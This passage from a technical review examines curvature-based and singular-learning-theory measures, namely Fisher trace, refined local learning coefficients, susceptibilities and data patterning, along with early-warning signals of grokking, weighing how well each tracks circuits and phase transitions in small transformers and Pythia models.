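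The wrong-partner test shows where this agreement comes from. A further measure, gain Fisher, is the curvature of the predictions when one scales a component's whole output up or down. The table gives the median correlation between changes in each geometric measure and changes in three different ablation effects:

| Ablation effect used | Fisher trace | Direction count | Gain Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
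| The component's own | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Median of all components | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| A random other component's | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Changes in a component's Fisher trace track the median component almost as well as they track the component itself. Someone watching one attention head's trace would therefore learn when the whole model was becoming more or less dependent on its components, but little about that head. The trace also followed the circuit (0.56) only slightly better than it followed the other 118 components (0.49).

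The trace still contains some information specific to its component. The median of 144 curves is much smoother than any single curve, which raises its correlation with the trace. Another single component's curve is a fairer comparison because it is about as noisy, and its correlation is lower, at 0.26. For 82% of the components, the component's own effect fits the trace better than a typical other component's effect does.

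Ji and colleagues also examined where the changes in the Fisher trace come from. They built hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints, and used them to divide the change in each component's trace among the parts of the network. Later parts, which read the component's output, accounted for 44% of the change. Earlier parts, which supply its input, accounted for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. The own-weight share had the same sign as the total change in 49% of cases, about what chance would give. So a component's curvature can rise a good deal while its own weights change little or even pull it down, because the rest of the network has begun to use the component differently.

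Gain Fisher is nearly the same measurement as ablation, so its 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. Scaling an output by 1 + g changes the predictions by about ½g² times the gain Fisher when g is small, and ablation is the case g = −1. The result shows that the effect of a small scaling predicts the effect of complete removal, which is useful because a small scaling doesn't require choosing a replacement for the output. It doesn't show that the geometry of the weights is informative about the circuit. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with the ablation effect (0.07 for changes).

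### Why the count misses the circuit

The direction count passes the wrong-partner test, with a correlation of 0.40 for a component's own effect against a median of 0.13 for the wrong partners. But this result comes from the 118 components outside the circuit, where the correlation was 0.47, rather than the 26 in the circuit, where it was 0.09. The gap also appears among heads alone (0.48 against 0.10) and MLPs alone (0.26 against 0.08), so a different mix of component types doesn't explain it.

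Ji and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that a circuit component's growing influence comes mostly from directions that the task already constrains, which barely changes the count. Suppose one parameter direction has x = 100, so it adds 0.495 to the count. If the component becomes more important and the curvature in that direction rises tenfold, the direction adds 0.4995, an increase of about 1%, while its contribution to the Fisher trace grows tenfold.

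Even a perfect estimate of λ would not measure the strength of a parameter's effect. λ could rise when a component takes on new constraints, but stay flat while the model comes to rely heavily on that component.

The count also has no natural value. If there were a clear gap between the constrained directions and the free ones, the estimate would level off once the sampler's settings were strict enough to include all the constrained ones. In Pythia-1B it doesn't. Let τ be the inverse temperature and r the spread of the draws, measured in units of the typical weight. For an attention head with half its Fisher trace equal to 0.05, and with the median growth that Ji and colleagues measured at the final checkpoint, the estimate would be:

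| Setting τr² | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 140 |
| 100,000 | 540 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,150 |

The largest possible coefficient for a head is about 1.05 million, half its number of parameters. The estimate grows about fourfold with each of the last two steps and even faster beyond them. A reported coefficient of 140 would therefore depend on the settings as much as on the head.

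### Components that stand in for each other

A component can take part in a computation even though removing it alone doesn't change the output and its separate λ is 0. In an example from Ji and colleagues, two components have strengths a and b, and the output is a + b − ab, at a = b = 1. Setting either strength to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error relative to an output of 1 is u²v². If one component stays fixed at 1, the loss is flat in the other, so each component has a separate λ of 0, while the two together have λ = 1/2.

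The eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B overlap in this way. Removing all of them does far more damage than the sum of the eight single removals. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in the summed effects of removing each head alone (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Adding up component-level readings would therefore miss when the group as a whole becomes important.

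Measuring pairs of components directly helps a little. Ji and colleagues computed how much one component's strength changes the model's response to another, and compared this with how much the effect of ablating both differs from the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. Across three new batches of inputs, the median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs from the circuit and about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The difference appeared in all three batches, but the correlation is too weak to identify a particular pair.

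### Natural text and the choice of units

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also estimated each component's LLC with a slower, more exact sampling method. Components with higher estimates generally had larger ablation effects, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs). When they repeated this on brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16, and −0.18 among heads alone.

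The drop is partly due to limited evidence. The natural text had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and nobody had identified the circuit that handles it. The strength of the intervention does not explain the drop, because changing each output by only 1% gave 0.19. In practice, the LLC would be used on ordinary text in models whose circuits are unknown, and this experiment provides only slight support for that use.

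The units used to measure the weights matter just as much. In the main analysis, the random draws moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When the draws instead moved every weight by the same absolute amount, and the overall size of the moves also changed, the correlations rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on the synthetic strings and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text, with the same network and ablation effects. The true λ does not depend on units, so this difference comes entirely from measuring at finite settings.

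Even the direction of a trend can depend on the units. These are the values of half the Fisher trace for the first head of the first layer:

| Units | Step 0 | Step 2,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical weight at the final checkpoint | 0.167 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Typical weight at the same checkpoint | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.054 |

The curvature falls to about a third of its initial value in the first row and rises more than fivefold in the second. Both ways of measuring displacement are legitimate. A given displacement is the same absolute change in the weights throughout training in the first row, and the same percentage change in the second. A reader who saw only one row could easily interpret it as the head becoming simpler or more complex.

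### How much is only curvature

Ji and colleagues also tested whether estimating the LLC by sampling measures anything beyond curvature. They sampled weights only where the model's predictions hardly change, and computed both the true loss and its quadratic approximation at each sample. When sampling moved each weight by about 2.5% of its typical size, the two average losses typically differed by 0.04%. At the final checkpoint, the sampled estimates ranked the 144 components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997.

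That near-perfect agreement is partly due to the setting, since the estimate reduces to a multiple of the trace when every x is small. At stricter settings, the estimate becomes the direction count, which ranks components differently but also depends only on curvature. At τr² = 10,000, the first correction for everything beyond curvature was typically 0.032% of the estimate. Up to that point, the measurements show no sign of the subtler degeneracy that distinguishes λ from a count of curved directions. That degeneracy might still appear at tolerances too small to sample.

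The usual SGLD chains give different estimates because they leave the region where the predictions hold. With the reference software's standard settings, the chains moved the weights by about three to seven times the weights' typical size. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 test conditions because the sampler was in effect training the model on the test strings. When the pull toward the original weights was strong enough to keep the chains close, the loss gradient was negligible by comparison, so the draws reflected only the prior.

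Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD with their own settings on every component and on the whole model at all 154 checkpoints. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the average loss rose from 1.38 at the checkpoint to 10.56 over the SGLD draws. Guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.83, so the sampled networks had lost almost everything the model had learned.

The estimate can rise over training simply because the checkpoint's loss falls. It is a multiple of the difference between the draws' loss and the checkpoint's loss. If the draws' loss stays at about, say, 9.8, then a fall in the checkpoint's loss from 3.0 to 1.4 raises the difference from 6.8 to 8.4. In Pythia-1B, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with the checkpoint's loss. After step 2,000, the draws' loss varied more relative to the changes in the estimate, so the checkpoint's loss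 explains less of the later curve.

The mirror effect may also have contributed to the small language model's rising curve in the previous section, because its draws were also far from the checkpoint. Plotting the draws' average loss beside the estimate would show whether it did, with no extra computation. If the draws' loss is flat, the estimate is just the loss curve turned upside down.

For single components, the far-ranging estimate rose with a simple probe's ability to read from the model's activations how far back the matching bracket was. The correlation was 0.46 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step, and no local measure of curvature showed this relationship. But the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the two share a slow trend but not the timing of their changes. The geometric measure most similar to the estimate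 was the rate at which the loss grows beyond its quadratic (bowl-shaped) approximation. That measure also follows a trend common to nearly all components, and it does not distinguish the ones that carry out the computation.

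## What to measure when one number is too few

A single estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for a whole network can miss opposing changes in the network's parts. For example, if one attention head's LLC rises by 10 and another's falls by 10, the whole-network estimate may hardly change. Refined LLCs measure one component at a time, or how tightly one kind of data constrains the parameters. Susceptibilities measure how a component's measurement would change if the training data changed slightly. These methods can produce hundreds of thousands of numbers per checkpoint, too many for a person to monitor.

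### Refining by component and by data

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, define a weight-refined LLC by freezing every parameter outside the chosen component at its trained value. The volume V(ε) then includes only the settings of the component's own parameters that keep the loss within ε, and λ is again the exponent. For a data-refined LLC, they replace the training loss with the loss on other data, such as computer code. Both refinements can apply at once. The sampler needs only small changes so that it moves just the component's parameters and computes the loss on the chosen data.

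The coefficients of a network's components don't add up to the coefficient of the whole network. Suppose the loss is (u + v)², with u and v as separate components. With v frozen at 0, the loss is u², so u has λ = 1/2. By symmetry, v also has λ = 1/2. But u and v together have λ = 1/2 as well, which is less than the sum of their separate coefficients. When components can replace each other, as in the earlier example, the sum is instead less than the coefficient of the whole. Measuring each head separately therefore adds information about a network but doesn't divide its total coefficient among the heads.

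Data refinement has a different weakness. A network trained on mixed text may be near a minimum of the loss on that mixture but at a point where the loss on code still slopes. As the earlier calculation showed, even a slight slope can greatly lower an estimate.

### Attention heads that separate into types

Wang and colleagues applied these measurements to the two-layer language model from the stage experiments, which has 16 attention heads. They first identified each head's function without using the LLC. For each head, they replaced its output with its average, found the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and matched those tokens to templates. This confirmed the two previous-token heads and two induction heads already known from those experiments. Another first-layer head attends to the current token. The other eleven heads help to complete multigrams, which are common sequences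 of tokens that may have gaps, such as "neither ... nor".

The heads' weight-refined LLC curves looked much alike early in training but diverged later, and a standard clustering program sorted them by shape into groups that matched the head types. Because the type labels came from ablation, this is an independent check of the kind the whole-network stages lacked. Multigram heads that had memorised more sequences also ended with higher LLC estimates. The number of sequences accounted for about 80% of the variation in each layer, but one layer had only five such heads and the other only six.

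The sum of each head's curvatures also partly separated the types, but less well than the estimated LLC did, with noisier curves and less clear groups in the second layer. The estimated LLC still measured the effect of large disturbances, because Wang and colleagues set nβ to about 30. At that setting, an estimate of 30, in the middle of the range for these heads, means that moving one head's weights raised the model's loss by 1 on average. That increase reduces the probability of the correct token to about 37% of its former value (as a geometric mean).

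At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text, but on code one head's estimate was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this one did involve more punctuation and special characters. Its estimate on code also peaked several thousand steps later than the other head's, and ablation confirmed that the two heads had formed at different times.

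### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to look for cooperation between layers. They suspected that learning complex sequences would displace simpler ones. They measured what each head contributed to simple sequences with a refined LLC whose data were the outputs of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple multigrams.

Early in training, these readings were close to those on ordinary text. During LM3, they began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads and to rise for the second-layer ones. The whole-network estimate barely changed in that stage, so it gave no hint of the opposite movements. The fall was surprising because ablation showed that the first-layer heads were involved in predicting multigrams throughout training. The team guessed that these heads had begun to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer, and tested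 the idea in three ways:

- **Ablation at two checkpoints.** At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped to complete words such as "transformation". By the end of training, it mattered most for closing brackets and quotation marks, as did a particular second-layer head.
- **Path patching.** The team replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to that second-layer head. From about the predicted time, this raised the loss on nested brackets. On brackets that were not nested, it had little effect by the end of training.
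- **Composition scores.** These measure how far a later head reads from the directions in which an earlier head writes. The scores between multigram heads in the two layers rose together during LM4.

The evidence for the circuit is good because none of these tests uses the LLC. But the path-patching test covered only one of the six second-layer multigram heads and used synthetic sentences. The refined LLC suggested where to look, and we can't tell from one success how often such leads would be false.

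### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC shows how a component stands with respect to one set of data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how the reading would respond if the data changed. Let q be the training distribution and q′ another one, such as legal text, and mix them in the proportions 1 − h and h. Let φ be the excess loss when only one component's parameters move, so that its average over the draws, times nβ, is the refined LLC estimate. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which this average changes as h rises from zero:

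$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi,\; L'-L\right)$$

L and L′ are the losses on the old and new data, and Cov is the covariance over draws at h = 0. The second equality removes the need to retrain the network or sample again for each new dataset. A draw's weight is proportional to e^(−nβL), so a small h multiplies it by e^(−nβh(L′ − L)). Draws with a higher loss on the new data than on the old become rarer. If φ is also high in those draws, its average falls.

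The new "dataset" can be a single token in its context. Here are four invented draws for one head and two tokens, where each token's column gives its loss minus the average loss:

| Draw | Head's excess loss φ | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

For token A, the average product of the two columns is 0.0675 and the product of their averages is 0.05, so the covariance is 0.0175 and χ is −0.0175. For token B, χ is +0.0175. Changes that impair the head make A less likely and B more likely. Baker and colleagues therefore take a negative value, measured relative to the head's average, as a sign that the head helps to predict the token. They call this "expression" and the opposite "suppression".

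These susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the effect of ablating the same head on the same token, in the two heads and two datasets that Baker and colleagues plotted. The team takes this to mean that susceptibilities add information. The low correlation also means that a susceptibility can't replace ablation for measuring how much a prediction depends on a head.

### The response matrix

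A response matrix is a table of susceptibilities with a row for each token (or dataset) and a column for each network component, such as an attention head. In principal component analysis of this matrix, the first principal component is the weighted combination of columns that varies most across rows. The second varies most among combinations uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each principal component thus pairs a pattern in the data with a group of heads.

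For the same two-layer model, Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets and analysed the two layers separately:

| Component | Share of variation, first layer | Share, second layer | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets from word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences from word endings |
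| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets from other tokens, less clearly |

All heads have similar weights in the first component. In the second, all five heads of the known induction circuit have positive weights, and all the other heads have negative weights. The induction circuit stood out in the same way in all four training runs the team examined. This is a success because the analysis used no information about which heads belonged together.

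Part of the first component may come from how the susceptibilities are estimated. Baker and colleagues average φ over draws that move only one head, but average L′ − L over draws that move the whole network. Each susceptibility therefore includes an extra term, equal to the head's average φ times the difference in average L′ − L between the two sets of draws. For a given token, the whole-network average is the same for every head, so it adds a pattern that all heads share. The tokens at the positive end of the first component fit this explanation because they are word endings, repetitions and closing brackets, which a trained network predicts well but a badly disturbed one does not.

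There is less evidence from larger models. According to *Patterning*, Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and half the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. (A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to split a model's internal activity into simpler features.) Measuring every attention head at one checkpoint cost Baker and colleagues about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. They don't expect principal components alone to reveal interesting structure in larger models, and they leave open whether more elaborate analysis would.

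The loss kernel, a related probe that does not involve the components, is a table of the covariances between the losses on pairs of inputs, taken over similar draws. An entry is large when the same parameter changes raise the loss on both inputs, which suggests that the network uses the same internal mechanisms for both. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs give about 500,000 distinct entries.

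### Patterning: choosing data to change the network

Everything so far in this section concerns observation. *Patterning* runs the method in reverse and asks which change in the data would produce a desired change in the readings. Let dh be a list of small changes in the weights of the training examples, and dμ the resulting changes in the components' average readings. With χ now standing for the whole response matrix (components as rows here), and constant factors left out,

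$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

The pseudoinverse χ† gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, or comes closest to it. If the target matches one principal component, this change reweights the data along that component's pattern. Weaker components need larger changes. In the original two-layer model, the first component accounts for 95.75% of the variation across all 16 heads and the second for 2.24%. For a data change of a given size, each component's response is proportional to the square root of its share, so the second component needs a change about 6.5 times as large for the same response.

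#### Speeding up or blocking the induction circuit

The team scored tokens in the training text on the second component, where strongly negative scores mark repeated sequences. They then trained new models with the same architecture, multiplying the loss on tokens that scored below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. The team trained four models for each setting.

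| Weight on repeated sequences | Induction heads | Second component's share, one model each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | One, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier, stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The intervention worked in both directions. The second component's share, in the last column, is low when the circuit is missing but doesn't rise as the circuit grows stronger, so someone monitoring the circuit could at best use it to tell whether the circuit is present.

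Setting the weight to 0 had side effects. The responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words also shifted somewhat. Of the four settings, this one had the highest loss on ordinary text, and the unmodified weighting had the lowest.

The result doesn't show that susceptibilities were necessary. A network that gets no training signal from repeated sequences is unlikely to build a circuit for them, however the sequences were chosen. The natural comparison would have been to choose tokens with a simple search for repeated pairs, but none of the four settings did this. The search would also have required far less computation than the susceptibilities, which required about 500 times as much as training the model once.

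In two simpler checks, the team edited the training text by hand and looked at a two-dimensional map of tokens arranged by their susceptibilities. The original map has a fin-shaped region where spaces are ordered by how many spaces come before them. Removing long runs of spaces from the text broke up this fin, and adding long runs of closing braces produced a similar fin for braces. Both checks show that the susceptibilities change with the data, although neither used the inverse formula.

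#### Choosing between two bracket rules

In the other main experiment, small transformers had to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses was correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the counts. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because they satisfy only the counting rule.

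Both rules have the same training loss, so Bayesian theory favours the one with the lower λ. To change the balance, the team estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would affect the LLC of networks that had learned each rule. If the two sets of responses are uncorrelated and equally large, the inverse formula reduces to weighting each string by the difference between its two responses. The team then looked at the strings with the largest differences, described them in words, and generated more of the same kind:

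- **"Almost nested" strings** are correctly nested apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding them should raise the LLC of networks that check nesting.
- **"Almost equal" strings** have counts that differ by two and tend to have more closing than opening parentheses along the way. Adding them should raise the LLC of networks that compare counts.

Each kind replaced part of the ordinary incorrect strings, and the team trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

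| Training set | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings | Measured effect on the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | (baseline) |
| Almost nested | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting |
| Almost equal | 0.497 | Fell for both, much more for nesting |

With "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to compare counts. With "almost equal" strings, more networks learned to check nesting. The outcome moved in the predicted direction both times, even though the original training examples of both answers remained in the training set. But the predicted mechanism held only for the "almost nested" strings. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to make counting more complex and instead made nesting simpler. *Patterning* suggests that the changes were too large for a formula that assumes infinitesimal ones. They were certainly large, since about 0.5% of random strings are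 "almost nested", but such strings made up more than a third of the incorrect examples in the modified set.

If both rules reach zero loss on every string, the reweighting cannot have worked by changing λ itself. Changing the strings' weights by factors between 1/10 and 10 changes the total loss at any nearby parameter setting by a factor in the same range. This changes the constant in the volume law but not the exponent, λ. The estimate of λ can still change, because at finite settings it depends on curvature. A Bayesian explanation also remains possible, because with finite data the posterior depends on the actual volumes, including the constant.

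There is also an explanation that doesn't involve volumes. Most "almost equal" strings break the nesting rule at many positions but miss equal counts by only two, so they favour a network that has started to check nesting. "Almost nested" strings break the nesting rule only at the end. Someone who knew the two rules might have chosen both kinds of string for that reason. Comparing them with strings picked by how narrowly each rule rejects them would show whether the susceptibilities added anything.

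Even so, this is closer to a causal test than matching curves to stages, because the team changed the training data and predicted the result. But it doesn't isolate degeneracy as the cause, since changing the data also changes the gradients.

### How many numbers are enough

For the two-layer model, the options differ enormously in size:

| Measurement | Numbers per checkpoint | What it separated |
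|---|---|---|
| Whole-network LLC | 1 | Stages of training |
| One refined LLC per head | 16 | Types of head |
| The same, on ordinary text and on code | 32 | The two induction heads |
| Susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens | 320,000 | The induction circuit from the other heads |

The share of variation that principal components explain is a poor guide to how many to keep when using them to shrink the last row. A common rule keeps components until they cover 95% of the variation. In the original model, that rule would keep only the first, which is nearly the same for every head, and discard the one that identifies the induction circuit. The shares also depend on how one builds the table. When Baker and colleagues used whole datasets at many checkpoints instead of single tokens at the end of training, the second component's share rose to 10.76%. A small share doesn't make a component unimportant.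 The share can be small because few tokens involve the component, or because one large pattern dominates, as with the drift common to the components of Pythia-1B.

Monitoring also requires fixed axes. If an analyst recomputes the components at every checkpoint, they can change order or flip sign, and a jump in "component 2" may mean only that the label now refers to a different pattern. The analyst can avoid this by fixing a few directions at a reference checkpoint and projecting each later table onto them, which gives few enough curves for a person to follow. But the directions come from structures that existed at the reference checkpoint, so a new circuit may hardly affect the curves. Plotting how much of each new table lies outside the chosen directions partly addresses this, although a circuit that accounts for as little of the variation as the second layer's second component (0.39%)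 could easily be lost in the sampling noise.

A fixed set of directions gives people fewer numbers to look at but doesn't save much computation. The sampler still has to run separately for every component, and at about $5,000 per checkpoint, following Pythia-1.4B through 20 checkpoints would cost about $100,000. Measuring fewer heads would cost less, and Baker and colleagues report preliminary signs that this loses little information. But choosing the heads in advance requires knowing which ones will matter.

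## Which quantities move before a sudden gain in test accuracy

A curve can warn the person watching it only if it moves before the event. Most attempts to find such a curve use grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early, does poorly on other examples for a long time, and then improves on them quite suddenly. Grokking is a good test case because training loss and training accuracy do not show that the change is coming. It also has no accepted order parameter, and *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) calls the order parameter "elusive".

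A signal's lead time depends on which point in the gain it is measured against. Suppose test accuracy starts to climb at step 1,000 and reaches 98% at step 3,000, and some quantity jumps at step 1,500. The jump comes 1,500 steps before accuracy reaches 98%, but 500 steps after the climb starts, so the gain is already visible in test accuracy by then.

### Critical slowing down

The main theoretical reason to expect a warning is critical slowing down. A system resting in a valley returns to the bottom after a small push, and the return takes longer as the valley flattens towards a tipping point. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) lists ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures among the cases where researchers have looked for this effect. In the simplest model, x is the displacement from the bottom, k is the recovery rate and σ is the strength of the random pushes dW:

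$$dx = -k\,x\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The displacement x settles into a steady distribution with variance σ²/(2k). Its autocorrelation at lag 1, the correlation between x now and x one time unit later, is e^(−k).

| Recovery rate k | Variance | Autocorrelation at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | σ² | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 5σ² | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 50σ² | 0.99 |

As k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can measure both without knowing where the tipping point is.

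This is hard to use on neural networks because they are singular models, whose loss landscapes are always flat in many directions. In a perfectly flat direction k is zero, so the parameters wander with an autocorrelation near 1 whether or not anything is about to change. The variance from nearly flat directions also hides changes in the others. If 900 directions have k = 0.001, their variances add up to 450,000σ². When k in one more direction falls from 1 to 0.1, the total rises by only 4.5σ², or 0.001%, so an analyst would have to know in advance which direction to watch.

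Early warning signals can be unreliable even in a system with only two variables. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a system with a position and a velocity, which every parameter also has when a network is trained with momentum. When friction is strong, the autocorrelation of the position is always close to 1, so it has little room to rise, and the velocity shows no slowing even at the tipping point.

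Changing the training settings can also produce the same signal. In a direction with curvature μ, a gradient step with learning rate η removes a share ημ of the displacement, so k is about ημ per step. Halving the learning rate therefore halves k, even though the landscape is the same. Changes in noise can also hide the signal. If σ² and k both fall tenfold, the variance stays the same, though the autocorrelation still rises. For reasons like this, *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends checking that both measures show the same trend. It also requires each stretch of data to be roughly stationary, but a network's weights drift steadily during training.

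Some transitions may give no such warning. The theory applies when the current state loses its stability, and *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) derives a similar growth in response for random graphs near continuous transitions. But in the Bayesian transition described earlier, the preferred solution changes at a critical sample size. Both valleys can keep their shape throughout, so k need not fall.

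### The local learning coefficient during grokking

The strongest LLC result comes from *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, which trained two-layer networks of squaring units to add modulo 53. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then declined as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The sampler used only the training data, so the test examples did not directly affect the estimate.

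An estimate of the Hessian trace also peaked before the gain, at about the same time. The two curves separated only after test accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. For this event, the trace was therefore about as early an indicator as the LLC. The LLC curve also closely mirrored the test loss, which anyone with held-out examples can compute directly. An average over 100 seeds doesn't show how many individual runs peaked before the gain.

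The paper interprets the fall as a move from a memorizing solution with a high λ to a generalizing one with a low λ, but its own formulas suggest the opposite order. With K hidden units and addition modulo p, λ is at most pK/2 for memorizing and equals K(3p − 1)/2 for generalizing. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, that is at most 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for generalizing. The order reverses if the generalizing solution effectively uses fewer than about a third of its hidden units, and the paper does allow for an effective number smaller than K. The memorizing formula also holds the first layer's weights fixed, so it leaves out anything they would add to λ. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether λ should rise or fall here.

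Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same sums, and 168 of them grokked. He estimated the LLC of those 168 before and after the gain in test accuracy, to test an idea from chemistry that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The fit was weak. Its slope was negative, which he counts as agreement, although the formula as he writes it gives a positive slope for any positive temperature. When he repeated the test on 60 small autoencoders, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions. Reaction rates in chemistry depend on the height of the barrier between two states, which he did not measure in either experiment but names as the next thing to try.

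In a footnote, he also mentions a case, fitting a sine-like curve, where the memorizing network had the lower LLC estimate. The memorizer was a wide network whose units output zero for negative input, and the generalizer was a linear model built from sines and cosines. He gives no data, and the two models have different parameters, so they aren't competing solutions in the same loss landscape. Still, the case suggests that a low LLC may not indicate generalization when comparing different architectures.

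### The dimension of internal representations

A quantity can also be computed from the network's activations instead of its weights. A small transformer's last layer may represent each token as a list of 128 numbers, or a point in 128-dimensional space. These points usually lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. *Less is More* (2025) estimates the surface's dimension around each point, called the local intrinsic dimension, and averages the estimates.

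The estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the ratio r₂/r₁ has a median of 2^(1/d). The median is 2 on a line and 1.07 in ten dimensions, because in many dimensions most of a point's near neighbours are almost equally far away. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of d.

*Less is More* trained transformers to add modulo 197 on between 10% and 50% of all the sums, with five seeds for each training set size. The average dimension rose during the first few thousand steps. In the runs that grokked, it then dropped as test accuracy started to climb. The drop therefore gives no earlier warning than test accuracy does, although the paper describes it as predicting grokking. Its advantage is that measuring it requires only the training examples, though this takes about 48 CPU core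 hours per run.

Networks trained on 10% or 15% of the sums did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and their dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat. That contrast is useful because few of these studies report how their quantity changed in failed runs. But the failed runs also had the smallest training sets, and the dimension may depend on training set size. Networks like Lakkapragada's would make a fairer test, because about a third of them grokked on training sets of a single size.

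In a different task, classifying emotions in dialogue, the same measure fell from about 9.9 to 7.25 during the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 as the network overfitted. The loss on held-out examples also began rising after the first pass, so the two again moved together.

A rival measure, spectral entropy, has been used to forecast when grokking will occur. It describes how evenly variation is spread over directions, and it falls towards a threshold before grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) fits the time remaining until grokking as a power of the gap to that threshold, with an exponent of 1.65. The fit explains about half the variation in remaining time. Its 1,428 points come from only ten seeds, all from runs that grokked.

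The reported warning of about 12,000 steps starts when the prediction first comes within 20% of the true value. Someone in the middle of a run can't tell when that has happened, and a prediction that is only drifting past the right answer would also count. The paper also calls the law consistent with critical slowing down, but by the formula, the entropy speeds up as it approaches the threshold. When the gap has halved, 32% of the time remains, so the first half of the gap takes about twice as long to close as the second.

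### The commutator defect

The boldest claim of early warning concerns the order of training steps. Take two small batches of training examples, A and B. One gradient step on A followed by one on B leads to nearly the same parameters as B followed by A, and the difference between the two end points depends on how the loss curves. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, divides the size of that difference by the sizes of the two steps to get the commutator defect:

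$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert} \approx \frac{\lVert H_B g_A - H_A g_B\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

Here θ_AB is the end point after A then B, g is the gradient on a batch, H is the matrix of second derivatives on that batch, and η is a fixed step size of 0.001.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, with loss (θ − 1)² on A and ½(θ + 1)² on B. Training starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.1. A step on A followed by a step on B gives θ = 0.08, and the reverse order gives θ = 0.12, a difference of 0.04. From θ = 0, the step on A has length 0.2 and the step on B has length 0.1, so D = 0.04/(0.2 × 0.1) = 2.

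If the two minima are moved closer, to 0.1 and −0.1, the curvatures stay the same, the gradients become ten times smaller, and D becomes 20. The defect is roughly a curvature divided by a gradient, so it can rise just because the gradients shrink, as they tend to when a network fits its training data. With the loss normally used for classification, the curvature tends to shrink too, which would offset some of this effect. Plotting the size of the gradients next to the defect would show how much of a rise they explain.

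Xu's alarm triggers at the first step where the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three readings. Five measurements need 20 gradient computations, so checking every 100 steps adds about 20% to training compute and checking every 500 adds 4%, far less than tracking the LLC would add.

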